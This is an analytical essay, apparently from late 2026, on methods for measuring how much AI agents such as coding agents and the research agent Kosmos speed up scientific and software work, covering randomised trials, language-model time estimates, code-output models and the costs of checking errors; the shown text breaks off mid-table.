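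The main problem is that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. More of them refused to take part than in the first trial, and many who took part withheld the tasks they most wanted AI for. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take them 20 by hand. Another compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

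Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI cuts the time by 10% on six of them and by 80% on the other four, so all ten take 12.4 hours instead of 20, a saving of 38%. If the developer submits only the first six, the measured saving is only 10%. Random assignment can't correct this, because the developer left out the other four tasks before METR assigned anything.

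METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse because developers gave up less money by turning the trial down. Some developers were also less likely to finish a task after METR had forbidden AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks.

Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. If someone starts an agent on one task, works on a second while waiting, and finishes both after an hour, they might record an hour for each. The trial's data would then show two hours of work instead of one, which hides some of the time saved. Other errors may exaggerate the saving. Some developers said that the quality of their code or the number of tests they wrote depended on whether they could use AI. If they worked less thoroughly with it, part of the time saved came from doing less.

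Scientists who come to depend on a research agent could also refuse to work without it, so an evaluator who wants a comparison group without the agent has a reason to run the trial early.

### Trials outside software

A trial can measure whether people complete a task instead of how long they take. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

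Completion is a sensible measure for beginners, because someone who never finishes has no finishing time, but it doesn't capture hours saved by people who would have finished anyway. A trial of this size can also miss a moderate effect. With 153 people in two equal groups, it would detect a rise in completion from 20% without AI to 30% with it only about three times in ten. The participants were also novices doing hands-on work, whereas Kosmos analyses data for experts, so the result is weak evidence of how much time Kosmos saves.

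Another option is to fix the time and compare the results. Anthropic did this with Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to engineer gene therapies, on a task based on unpublished RNA sequences. Participants predicted how well some sequences would work, then designed better ones. Dyno had tested 57 skilled people on the task since 2018 and told them to spend no more than two to three hours. Mythos Preview had a two-hour limit on its use of tools. On average, it outperformed three-quarters of the people on both parts and 90% of them on prediction, but it didn't beat the best person on either.

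That ranks the model among specialists on real biological data without anyone estimating how long the work would take, but it doesn't give a number of hours. A middling participant might match the model's score with another afternoon's work, or might never match it.

### What it would cost to time months of research

METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. At the same rate, one attempt at Edison's six months of work (1,044 hours) would cost $52,200, and the usual four attempts would cost $208,800. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers for tasks lasting several weeks, because many would have to quit their jobs. It would be even harder to find four people who can analyse gene activity in the entorhinal cortex and are free for six months.

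An evaluator also cannot time the same scientist twice on one project, because the scientist would already know the answer the second time. The evaluator can instead compare different projects, but the time they take varies so much that a trial needs many of them. Suppose two-thirds of projects take between half and twice the typical time. A trial would then need about 16 projects with the agent and 16 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that the agent halves the time. It would need about 150 of each to have the same chance of detecting a 20% saving.

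If the typical project takes six months by hand and the agent does halve the time, those 32 projects would take about 25,000 hours, which would cost $1.25 million at $50 an hour. If the typical project took one month instead, the cost would be about $209,000. Most laboratories couldn't afford the larger sum, but it is under 2% of the $70 million that Edison raised in its first funding round.

### Trials that a laboratory could run

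A faster approach is to time specialists on a random sample of an agent's analyses, but adding up these times assumes that the analyses would take just as long if done together. An evaluator can test this by giving a few specialists several consecutive analyses from one run. If each takes 1.5 hours separately, but five in a row take 5 hours instead of 7.5 because people learn the dataset only once, the evaluator should reduce the total by a third.

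Giving everyone the same task removes the differences between projects, so a trial needs fewer people. METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 used the same task for everyone, though it had no group without AI. METR also suggests shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which should make people more willing to accept a week without AI. However, the result of a single-task trial may apply only to that task.

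A laboratory could learn about ordinary research by randomising its own projects. Its scientists would list everything they planned to start that year before a coin flip decided which projects could use the agent. The laboratory would count every project on the list, including abandoned ones, so that scientists couldn't drop awkward projects unnoticed. They could still leave projects off the list, as METR's developers did.

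Randomising people or teams avoids that problem, because whoever has the agent can use it for everything. METR warns that this design makes it harder to recruit people who don't want to give up AI, and needs more participants to detect the same effect. If every team got the agent eventually, but in random order, keen teams would have a reason to join.

A company that sells an agent could also give out free access by lottery. Edison already gives academics some free use of its products. If too many applied, it could choose the winners at random and ask all applicants to log their hours on the project they had described. Winners and losers would be equally enthusiastic on average, and nobody would have to give up a tool they already had. Some losers would buy runs or use another agent, which would make the measured saving too small, so the evaluator would have to ask them about that too.

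## Estimating unaided time from records of the work

A laboratory that can't run a trial may still have records of how its staff used AI. Coding agents save a transcript of each session, with everything the user typed and every change the agent made. An evaluator can ask a language model to read these transcripts and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. If no transcripts exist, the evaluator can measure how much more people produce than they did before AI and infer the uplift from the increase.

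### Using a language model as the judge

In February 2026, METR tested a language-model judge on 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced with Claude Code in January. The procedure had five steps:

1. GPT-4o shortened each transcript by summarising what the agent did, but kept the code changes.
2. GPT-5 read the shortened transcript and decided which of the user's requests had succeeded.
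3. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful output. It gave no credit for rejected or abandoned work, for setting up agents, or for fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced.
4. METR divided the day into ten-minute windows and added up those in which the user typed at least one message. A window counted once, even if the user was working in several sessions.
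5. METR divided each day's estimated unaided time by the time in those windows.

The central estimates for the seven people ranged from 2.1 to 11.6 times as fast, or from about 1.5 to 13 after allowing for variation between days.

The person with the highest figure used Claude Code for 11.3 hours a day on 26 days, usually with two or three agents running at once. Multiplying the averages gives about 130 hours of unaided work a day, or nearly 20 person-months in January. By Edison's estimate, that is as much work as three Kosmos runs. The person with the lowest figure used Claude Code for 1.3 hours a day, which replaced about 2.7 hours of work. If AI made no difference to the rest of an eight-hour day, that person was about 1.2 times as fast overall.

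The ten-minute windows are a rough measure of assisted time. A short message can count as ten minutes, while an hour spent reading the output without typing isn't counted. In the most extreme session, a user sent two messages asking the agent to evaluate 23 software tools. The judge estimated the unaided time at 785 minutes and the speedup was 196, which implies that METR counted about 4 minutes of the user's time. If the user also spent an hour reading the results, the speedup was about 12.

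### Checking the judge against people and clocks

METR compared the judge's estimates with 34 human estimates. Four staff members had estimated the unaided time for 26 of their own transcripts, and one had estimated it for eight more from the resulting code changes and task descriptions. The judge's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and the correlation was 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, which compares estimates by their ratios.

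In most of the 34 cases, the judge's estimate was higher than the person's. Over a few days, METR also asked several staff members how many times faster Claude Code had made their work that day. Every answer was below the judge's central estimate for that person, and most were below its 90% confidence interval.

Nobody timed the same work without AI, so METR checked the judge only against people's guesses. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated unaided time by about 50%. If METR's staff did the same, even a judge that agreed with them perfectly would be about 50% too high, and correcting for this would lower the range from 1.5–13 to 1.0–8.7.

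In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Tamkin and McCrory compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's time estimates with recorded times for 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects. Developers had estimated the hours for these tasks in advance and then tracked them. The developers' estimates had a logarithmic correlation of 0.67 with the tracked times. Claude's had a correlation of 0.46, or 0.48 when it was given ten examples with known times.

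METR's judge may well be more accurate than Claude, because it had a record of each session, whereas Claude had only each task's title and description. But the judge's 0.83 is not comparable with these figures, because it measures agreement with people's guesses. If such guesses correlate with true times at 0.67, and the judge's estimates contain no information about true times beyond what is in the guesses, then its estimates would correlate with true times at only 0.83 × 0.67 = 0.56.

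Claude also overestimated how long short tasks take and underestimated long ones, and its estimates were too high overall. They were much more consistent than accurate. When Tamkin and McCrory reworded the question, the new estimates correlated with the old ones at 0.89 to 0.93.

Anthropic's main result comes from 100,000 conversations on Claude's website and apps. By Claude's estimate, the tasks would have taken people 1.4 hours on average without AI, and AI cut that time by 80%. Claude estimated both the unaided and the assisted time, and it couldn't see what users did after the conversation ended. An 80% saving would reduce a 1.4-hour (84-minute) task to about 17 minutes. If the user then spends half an hour checking and editing the result, the saving falls to 44%. Anthropic notes that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings, of 14% to 56%, and in some cases a loss.

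### What happens when three models judge the same work

In 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, adapted METR's method to work for which it had no transcripts. It took 7,524 code changes that people had merged into the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each estimated how long one engineer would need to make each change by hand, and Epoch used the middle of the three estimates.

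The three models agreed almost perfectly on which changes would take longer, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but much less on how many hours each would take. For a typical change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, so one model might estimate 4 hours and another 10. In a test on 20 changes, longer reasoning moved the estimates by only about 10%, and access to the full code barely changed them. Giving the models more information may therefore not show how many hours the work would really take.

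Epoch then added up the models' estimated hours for each working day of 41 core contributors. The total was 24 hours or more on 0.7% of those days in the third quarter of 2025 and on 8.2% in the second quarter of 2026. If every estimate were half the true value, the latest share would be 25%, because that many days had at least 12 estimated hours. The upward trend is therefore much more certain than the share for any one quarter.

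A day with an estimated 24 hours of work in these data doesn't prove that AI did the work. Epoch inferred working days from the dates on which contributors saved their changes, so someone who worked for three days and saved everything on the third could appear to have done it all in one day. Epoch has no independent record to check this against. It also warns that METR's validation doesn't apply to Epoch's estimates, because Epoch's judges read finished code instead of transcripts.

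### Why the true gain is probably lower

METR calls its figures a "soft upper bound" on uplift, and Epoch also treats its hours as an upper limit on the time saved. One reason is task substitution. One METR employee reviewed eight code changes and said 3.5 of them were work they would not have done without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the judge's estimate of the unaided time for all eight. Excluding them would nearly halve that estimate, but it would also remove some of the time spent with AI.

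Useful work can produce the same problem. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, or about 10 hours per fix. But Anthropic says the work wouldn't have happened otherwise, so it didn't save anyone four years.

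Transcripts also leave out tasks people did without AI, which are often those where it would have helped least. In METR's example, a researcher codes with Claude for four hours at four times the usual speed and spends another four hours in meetings, so the whole day is only 2.5 times as productive.

The judge also estimates how long a generic experienced engineer would take, but staff usually work on what they know best and would be faster. It tends to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. And because it evaluates each session separately, it may credit both attempts when a user starts again after a failed session.

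The bound is soft because some errors could make the estimate too low. People may gain even more from AI outside the coding agent, and a judge that underestimates how long large tasks take may underestimate the time saved on a large project. METR considers that unlikely to matter much for these seven people.

### Inferring uplift from the amount of code

Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere in the article, it gives the baseline as 2021–2025. The choice of baseline matters a little because output was flat until 2024 and rose during 2025, so eight times an average that includes 2025 would be a larger increase. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

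In July 2026, Kwa worked out what eight times as much code would imply about researchers' total output, using 2021–2024 as the baseline. The simplest version of the model is

*value* = *code*^β × *other work*^(1 − β),

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and assumes that AI doesn't speed up anything except coding. Code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, so the uplift is 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 2.83. METR used the same square-root formula in its example of the engineer who writes documents and pull requests. In Greenblatt's terms, the 2.83 is a serial labour acceleration.

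The formula assumes that people keep spending half their time on code. If extra code is a poor substitute for thinking and writing, they will spend less time on it once it becomes quick to produce. If it's a good substitute, they will spend more. Kwa therefore also uses a more general model, in which σ measures how easily one kind of work replaces the other. With *g* for the speedup in coding, *U* for the uplift and *M* for the increase in code,

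*U* = [β*g*^(σ − 1) + 1 − β]^(1 ÷ (σ − 1)) and *M* = *g*^σ ÷ *U*^(σ − 1).

Setting *M* to 8 and β to one half gives almost the same uplift for very different values of σ:

| σ | Speedup in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (the simple formula) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
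| 3 (very good substitutes) | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

In the first row, researchers produce eight times as much code in a third of the time they used to spend on it, so coding must have become 23 times as fast. They gain mainly from having more time for other work. In the last row, coding is only 4.2 times as fast, but they spend almost the whole day on it, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

Kwa points out that this depends on a mathematical coincidence. The uplift is least sensitive to σ when code output has risen by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4, which is close to 8. If output had risen twentyfold, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.4 for σ = 0.5 and 6.0 for σ = 2. So the method may become less informative as Anthropic's engineers produce more code.

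The result also depends heavily on the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa holds fixed. With a share of 30%, the simple formula gives an uplift of 1.9, and with 70% it gives 4.3. Anthropic could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how its researchers used to divide their time.

### Objections to the eightfold figure

AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, ten developers completed tasks with and without AI, and their code changes were 1.2 to 2.6 times as long when they could use it. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central figure, which reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. With this adjustment, a version of the model in which AI helps less with important code than with routine code gives an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1.

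Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase. Code output per person at Anthropic had reached 2.5 times the baseline by late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times in the next two quarters. Newer models would have to be much wordier than their predecessors to explain the later rise, and in Kwa's experience they are not.

The model also assumes that researchers divide their time to achieve as much as possible, and it gives too high an answer if they don't. They may, for example, produce code that is barely useful, or spend more time coding because it has become fun. A commenter on the forum copy of Kwa's post described a related problem, in which their team can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

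Kwa's central guess for the uplift from coding agents is about 2.5. His METR colleague Nate Rush agrees that it could plausibly be above 2, but thinks Kwa relies too much on one measure. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than to 8 times. The simple formula then gives an uplift of 1.6. But if AI also makes researchers' other work 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's original 2.83 rises to 3.2.

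### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even if Anthropic's researchers work 2.5 times as fast, its models won't improve 2.5 times as quickly, because progress also depends on computing power. In the appendix to Redwood Research's post on Mythos Preview, Greenblatt converts one into the other in two steps:

- *pace of algorithmic research* = *labour*^0.55 × *computing power for experiments*^0.45
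- *pace of AI progress* = ⅔ × *pace of algorithmic research* + ⅓

In the second formula, a third of progress comes from training larger models, and Greenblatt assumes that faster researchers don't speed this part up. If labour rises fourfold and computing power stays the same, research goes 4^0.55 ≈ 2.15 times as fast. Overall progress is then ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75 times as fast.

| Researcher uplift | Pace of algorithmic research | Pace of AI progress |
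|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (from Rush's objection) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 (Kwa's guess) | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 (staff poll for Mythos Preview) | 2.15 | 1.75 |
| 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 (Cotra's estimate) | 3.5 | 2.7 |

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. Over that range, a fourfold uplift would make progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast.

Anthropic has consistently given lower figures for progress than its staff give for their own productivity. In April 2026, it described the acceleration due to AI as "well short of" a doubling. In its public risk report that August, it put the speedup at less than twofold, though still large (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In a private version of the report, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from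 one of the indicators in the private version.

METR's own assessment, published in November, was also close to two. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on an index of AI abilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

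In its latest statement, the November system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic still does not count its threshold for AI-driven acceleration as crossed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects to that decision, given METR's estimate from a few days earlier. METR thinks Anthropic's models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold in July (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

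Estimating researcher uplift from the rate of progress is uncertain because the result depends heavily on the assumed labour exponent. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress 1.72 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formulas, that requires a researcher uplift of 3.8 if the labour exponent is 0.55, 2.8 if it is 0.7, and 11.5 if it is 0.3. METR's estimate of progress is therefore not enough to determine whether the researcher uplift is closer to Kwa's 2.5 or to Cotra's 10.

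### Applying these methods to a scientific agent

Scientific work leaves fewer comparable records than programming. Software companies have years of dated code changes from before AI, and each one passed some kind of review. A biology laboratory may have only a few dozen old notebooks, with no record of how long each analysis took.

Counting output is especially risky when an agent produces a lot of it. Suppose a scientist used to finish two data analyses a week, spending 30% of the week on them. With one Kosmos run a week, the count rises to 166, an 83-fold increase. Kwa's simple formula gives an uplift of 83^0.3 = 3.8, even if the scientist never reads the report. The general model gives an uplift from 2.0 for σ = 0.5 to 8.8 for σ = 2, because 83 is far from the value at which σ has no effect. The evaluator would have to count only the analyses that someone used.

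A judge's tendency to overestimate short tasks could also add up. If it estimates an hour for each analysis that takes 30 minutes, its total for a run of 166 analyses is 166 hours instead of 83. The same judge might guess too low if asked about the whole run at once. An evaluator could try both methods and report the difference.

A laboratory could check a judge on about 30 analyses that people had done by hand with their hours logged. Suppose the judge's estimates are typically 1.8 times the logged hours, and two-thirds of them fall within a factor of 2.5 of that typical value. The 95% interval for the correction factor is then about 1.3 to 2.5, which is wide but much better than no correction. The laboratory should keep using the same model as the judge, since switching models could more than double the estimated hours without any change in the work.

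Success is harder to recognise in science than in software. METR's judge counts a user as satisfied if they say "looks good" or move on to the next request. A programmer who moves on has often seen the code run, but a scientist can accept a claim that is found to be false in the laboratory months later. The 2025 version of Kosmos took no feedback during a run, so its records contain no such reactions. Conversations with its successor include them, but these reactions show only what the scientist thought at the time.

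People who judge scientific work face the same difficulty. In a biology exercise that Mowshowitz quotes from the Mythos 5.2 system card, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No submission to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders could estimate how long such a plan would take to write, but that estimate is little evidence of whether a laboratory could carry it out.

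## Subtracting checking, errors and unused work

To get from unaided time to net time saved for a research agent, an evaluator has to subtract four things:

*net time saved* = unaided time for the result used − preparation − reading and checking − repair − later cost of errors that nobody caught

Preparation includes cleaning the data and writing the research objective. Rodriques and Hinks warn that new users need some time to learn how to prompt Kosmos, and Mitchener and colleagues found that the wording of the objective affects the direction of the research. A newcomer may therefore wait hours for a report that answers a slightly different question from the one they meant to ask.

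The human time spent on a question includes the time spent on every run, even those that produced nothing useful. A scientist who runs Kosmos several times on one objective, as Rodriques and Hinks often do, may prepare the data only once but has to read every report. If each report takes 30 hours to check, checking three takes 90 hours, even if only one contains anything useful.

Uncaught errors often waste the time of people other than the user. If a colleague spends two weeks on an experiment based on a false claim, those 80 hours should be subtracted from the time saved, even though they won't appear on the user's timesheet.

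### How many of Kosmos's statements were right

Edison tested the 2025 version's accuracy. Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to check each one without seeing the code or papers behind it. The technical report gives the results as percentages, and the counts below are the only whole numbers that fit them.

| Type of statement | How the experts checked it | Supported |
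|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Did their own analysis of the same data | 85.5% (47 of 55) |
| Literature | Searched the scientific literature | 82.1% (23 of 28) |
| Interpretation | Judged whether it followed from the report | 57.9% (11 of 19) |
| All | | 79.4% (81 of 102) |

Interpretations made up less than a fifth of the statements but 8 of the 21 failures. The test included only 19 interpretations, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

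Even the 57.9% accuracy for interpretations may be too high, because Edison told the experts to assume that the results behind each interpretation were correct. If an interpretation depends on one data analysis, and errors in the two are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.855 × 0.579, or about 50%.

Edison also made the experts' job easier than a user's by clarifying statements when bad wording left an expert unsure, then asking again. But a user can open the notebook or paper that Kosmos cites, which the experts could not do.

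Checking takes so long because some errors are impossible to find just by reading the report. In one of the failures, Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between two measurements in a group of mice. The expert redid the analysis, found no significant correlation, and concluded that the software had somehow mixed up the values for some of the mice.

### Why the answer isn't 79.4% of six months

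Rodriques and Hinks wrote in the launch post that 79.4% of Kosmos's "conclusions" are accurate. But the experts rated individual statements, most of which were intermediate results, and the statements in a report don't all matter equally. Multiplying this percentage by the other headline figure, 6.14 months per run, therefore doesn't show that a run produces 0.794 × 6.14 = 4.9 months of correct work.

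How useful a report is depends on which claims are wrong, as well as how many. Suppose a report on whether a protein protects the heart contains 25 claims, and 20 of them (80%) are right. If the five errors concern side details, the scientist can correct them and keep the conclusion. If one of the errors is the step from "patients with more of this protein have less scarring" to "the protein prevents scarring", the 20 correct claims may be of little use.

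A conclusion that depends on several statements is also less reliable than any one of them. If it depends on three data analyses and one interpretation, and errors are independent, the probability that it is right is 0.855³ × 0.579, or 36%. Errors in real reports may cluster, which would make the figure higher but still well below 79.4%.

The scientist also doesn't know which claims are wrong. At Edison's overall error rate, a write-up with 100 claims contains about 21 errors, and finding them could mean checking all 100. The 4.9-month figure doesn't account for that time.

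Finally, a correct statement can be useless. Mitchener and colleagues note that their test didn't measure whether Kosmos had chosen analyses likely to produce interesting results. They suspect that interpretations scored poorly because Kosmos treats statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. It also tends to invent unusual measures that may be statistically sound but are hard to understand, so even a correct result can take a long time to read.

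### What scientists outside Edison found

Within weeks of the launch, *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) tested three Kosmos hypotheses about how cells and patients respond to radiation. It recalculated each result and compared it with results from thousands of randomly chosen genes or gene sets.

- Kosmos had proposed that cells with more active DNA repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that helps cells deal with DNA damage. Only four cell lines had complete data, and the correlation was weakly negative. About 76% of random gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong, so Nusrat and Nusrat rejected the hypothesis.
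- Kosmos had named two genes that might predict how breast cancer cells respond. One did no better than a typical random gene. The other, *CDO1*, had a correlation of 0.70, which only 0.39% of random genes matched.
- Kosmos had proposed a set of 12 genes to predict whether prostate cancer would return after treatment. It ranked patients by risk better than 98% of random sets did, but the estimated size of its effect on risk was unremarkable, so the result was ambiguous.

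Nusrat and Nusrat count this as one success, one failure and one uncertain result. Even the success may be weaker than it looks, because about 39 of the 10,000 random genes they drew did as well as *CDO1*. If Kosmos found *CDO1* by searching thousands of genes for a strong correlation, it was very likely to find one. Nusrat and Nusrat also used the same data as Kosmos, so they couldn't test whether the result holds in other cells.

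Each of these checks was a small research project, with its own statistical test and thousands of simulated comparisons. The p53 hypothesis made biological sense, so a scientist who only read the report might well have accepted it.

In *Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems*, Gulluoglu, Baby and colleagues (2026) gave Kosmos (apparently the 2025 version) two problems. The first was to find public data and identify what predicts whether a treatment for inflammatory diseases will fail. The report looked convincing, but Kosmos had missed two important datasets. It had also treated two other, nearly identical datasets as independent tests of its predictions.

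The researchers then combined data from nine studies into one table by hand, using AI to help with the coding, and ran Kosmos again on that table. Kosmos named many of the same genes as their own analysis. But when it used a similar method to predict treatment failure in patients from a study it hadn't learned from, it scored 0.51, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers' own models scored about 0.63.

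Kosmos did much better on the other problem, predicting properties of possible drugs from small datasets. It outperformed the human expert on two of three properties and roughly matched the expert on the third. But its report gave several scores for each property, which makes it tempting to quote the best one. The researchers also said they "did not have bandwidth" to check all its intermediate steps.

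The number of tasks Kosmos completed in these runs was a poor guide to their value. The run on drug properties was the most successful, but Kosmos completed only 45 tasks in it, compared with 111 in the first run on inflammatory diseases and 94 in the second. At 3.5 hours per task, the average in Edison's count, the run on drug properties would amount to 0.9 months of work and the first run on inflammatory diseases to 2.2 months.

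Checking doesn't always settle whether a claim is right. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited the records of their own research agent and three others, not including Kosmos, to see whether each claim matched its sources, the code and the experiments. Of 344 checks on the other three agents, 14 confirmed a mismatch and 172 were undecided because the records were too incomplete. The researchers had an interest in showing that their own agent keeps better records. The citations in a Kosmos report should help, but a scientist who spends an hour checking a claim and still can't decide has lost that hour and can't safely use the claim.

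These results are for particular versions of software that changes quickly. White and colleagues gave no new accuracy figure when they announced the rebuilt Kosmos in May 2026.

### Putting a price on an error

A tool that saves time but lets more errors through may or may not be worth using, depending on what an error costs. In October 2026, Lijo, the independent researcher who reanalysed METR's trial, proposed reporting two measurements and a number calculated from them:

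- *time saved* is the difference between the average time the task takes without AI and with it, up to the moment the worker hands over the result.
- *excess escaped errors* is the share of finished results that contain an error when people use AI, minus the share when they don't. An independent auditor checks both sets of results without knowing which is which.
- *break-even cost of an error* = time saved per task ÷ excess escaped errors per task

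Suppose a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks. It breaks even if each extra error takes 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes to fix later. If each takes 200 minutes, fixing them takes an average of 6 minutes per task, and the tool still saves 12. If each takes 1,000 minutes, fixing them takes 30 minutes per task, so the tool adds 12 minutes of work per task.

The calculation doesn't require the evaluator to decide how much time an error wastes. One laboratory might lose an afternoon following up a false claim, while another might lose months on an animal experiment, but both can compare their own loss with the same break-even point. Health economists use the same idea when they divide a treatment's extra cost by its extra benefit.

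Lijo applies it to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time. They saved 6.8 minutes each, but about 14 more in every hundred got the wrong answer, so using GPT-4 would break even if each extra wrong answer wasted about 49 minutes. A client who acted on a wrong answer would probably lose more than that.

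### Why people who check too little look faster

In a hypothetical example, two analysts need figures from three companies' accounts for a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. Both get the same AI draft, which contains two wrong figures. One checks the draft, corrects both figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, accepts it without checking and finishes in 6. The careless analyst appears to have saved 84 minutes and the careful one only 56. But the careless analyst saves more time overall only if each wrong figure takes less than 14 minutes to put right later.

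Lijo also built a mathematical model of this trade-off. It treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error, if there is one, rises with time:

*chance of finding the error* = 1 − e^(−*V* ÷ *κ*)

Here *V* is the time spent checking and *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error. If *κ* is 5 minutes, then 5 minutes of checking finds 63% of errors, 10 minutes finds 86% and 15 minutes finds 95%. Each extra minute finds fewer errors than the one before, and at some point further checking takes more time than it saves.

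Suppose a draft has a 20% chance of containing an error, and an error takes 10 minutes to repair if the worker catches it but wastes 600 minutes later if not. Under the model, it is best to check for about 16 minutes, after which 0.85% of drafts still contain an error. A worker who believes that the AI is wrong only 2% of the time will check for about 4 minutes and leave errors in 8.5% of drafts. That worker finishes about 12 minutes sooner but has a net loss of about 34 minutes per draft once the time wasted by missed errors is included.

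Underestimating the AI's reliability does much less harm than overestimating it. A worker who thinks the AI is ten times less reliable than it is wastes only about 7 minutes per draft on extra checking. Checking too much is therefore better than checking too little when stakes are high and nobody knows the agent's error rate.

In the model, a better AI also mostly saves checking time, without reducing undetected errors, until it is reliable enough that checking is no longer worthwhile. With these values, that happens when fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

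Nobody has tested this model on people. Lijo tested parts of it on an AI reviewer that checked drafts written by another AI. When the prompt gave the error rate as 3% instead of the true 30%, the reviewer checked about seven fewer of the nine figures it could look up, and it missed errors in 22.5% of drafts instead of none. This matches the prediction that misplaced trust makes work faster and worse, but the prompt also stated exactly how much each check and each error would count against the reviewer, which scientists rarely know. The consultants' results fit the prediction too, although the consultants may have checked little because a wrong answer in an experiment had no consequences for them.

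### How checking limits the speedup

However good an agent becomes, a task can't take less time than people spend preparing and checking it. This puts a limit on the speedup:

*speedup* ≤ unaided time ÷ (preparation + waiting + checking)

Waiting for the agent counts against the time saved only if the person can't do anything else in the meantime. If a run does six months of work and every claim is right, but a scientist spends 120 hours preparing and checking it, the speedup is at most 8.7.

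In 2025, OpenAI announced GDPval, which tests AI models on realistic professional tasks, and said that leading models could complete the tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". The speed figure compares the model's working time with the expert's and leaves out the time someone needs to review the result.

The GDPval paper, by Patwardhan and colleagues, includes that time. As Lijo recounts, an expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's version of it. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, and reviewers preferred its work to the expert's 39% of the time. If the expert reviews one draft and redoes the task from scratch whenever the model's version isn't better, the average time is

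4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes,

a speedup of 1.12. If the expert instead keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the average is (4.5 + 109) ÷ 0.39 = 291 minutes, a speedup of 1.39.

These figures may be too low, because an expert could often repair a draft instead of starting again, and a draft can be acceptable without being better than the expert's own work. But even if every draft were perfect, the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each one, so the speedup could not exceed about 3.6 (404 ÷ 113.5).

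GPT-5 is a 2025 model, and a better one would get closer to that limit. If reviewers preferred the better model's work 80% of the time, the speedup from a single draft would be about 2.1. A speedup above 3.6 would require experts to review faster or skip some reviews, and skipping reviews would let more errors through. The calculation also assumes that a review catches every error, so it leaves out the consequences of errors that reviewers miss.

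### A Kosmos run from gross to net

Suppose a scientist would need 370 hours to produce by hand the findings they use from one run. This is the figure from Edison's count if a person would read only 150 of the 1,500 papers. The scientist spends 20 hours on preparation and an hour checking each of 100 claims.

- *net time saved* = 370 − 20 − 100 = 250 hours, or 1.4 months
- *speedup* = 370 ÷ 120 = 3.1

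The checking time is the most uncertain of these inputs. Mitchener and colleagues don't say how many hours it takes. A scientist might confirm a statement about a paper in a few minutes, but repeating an analysis could take the full two hours that Edison allows per analysis. The table shows the net saving for 75 and 100 claims.

| Time to check each claim | 75 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 313 h (1.8 months) | 300 h (1.7 months) |
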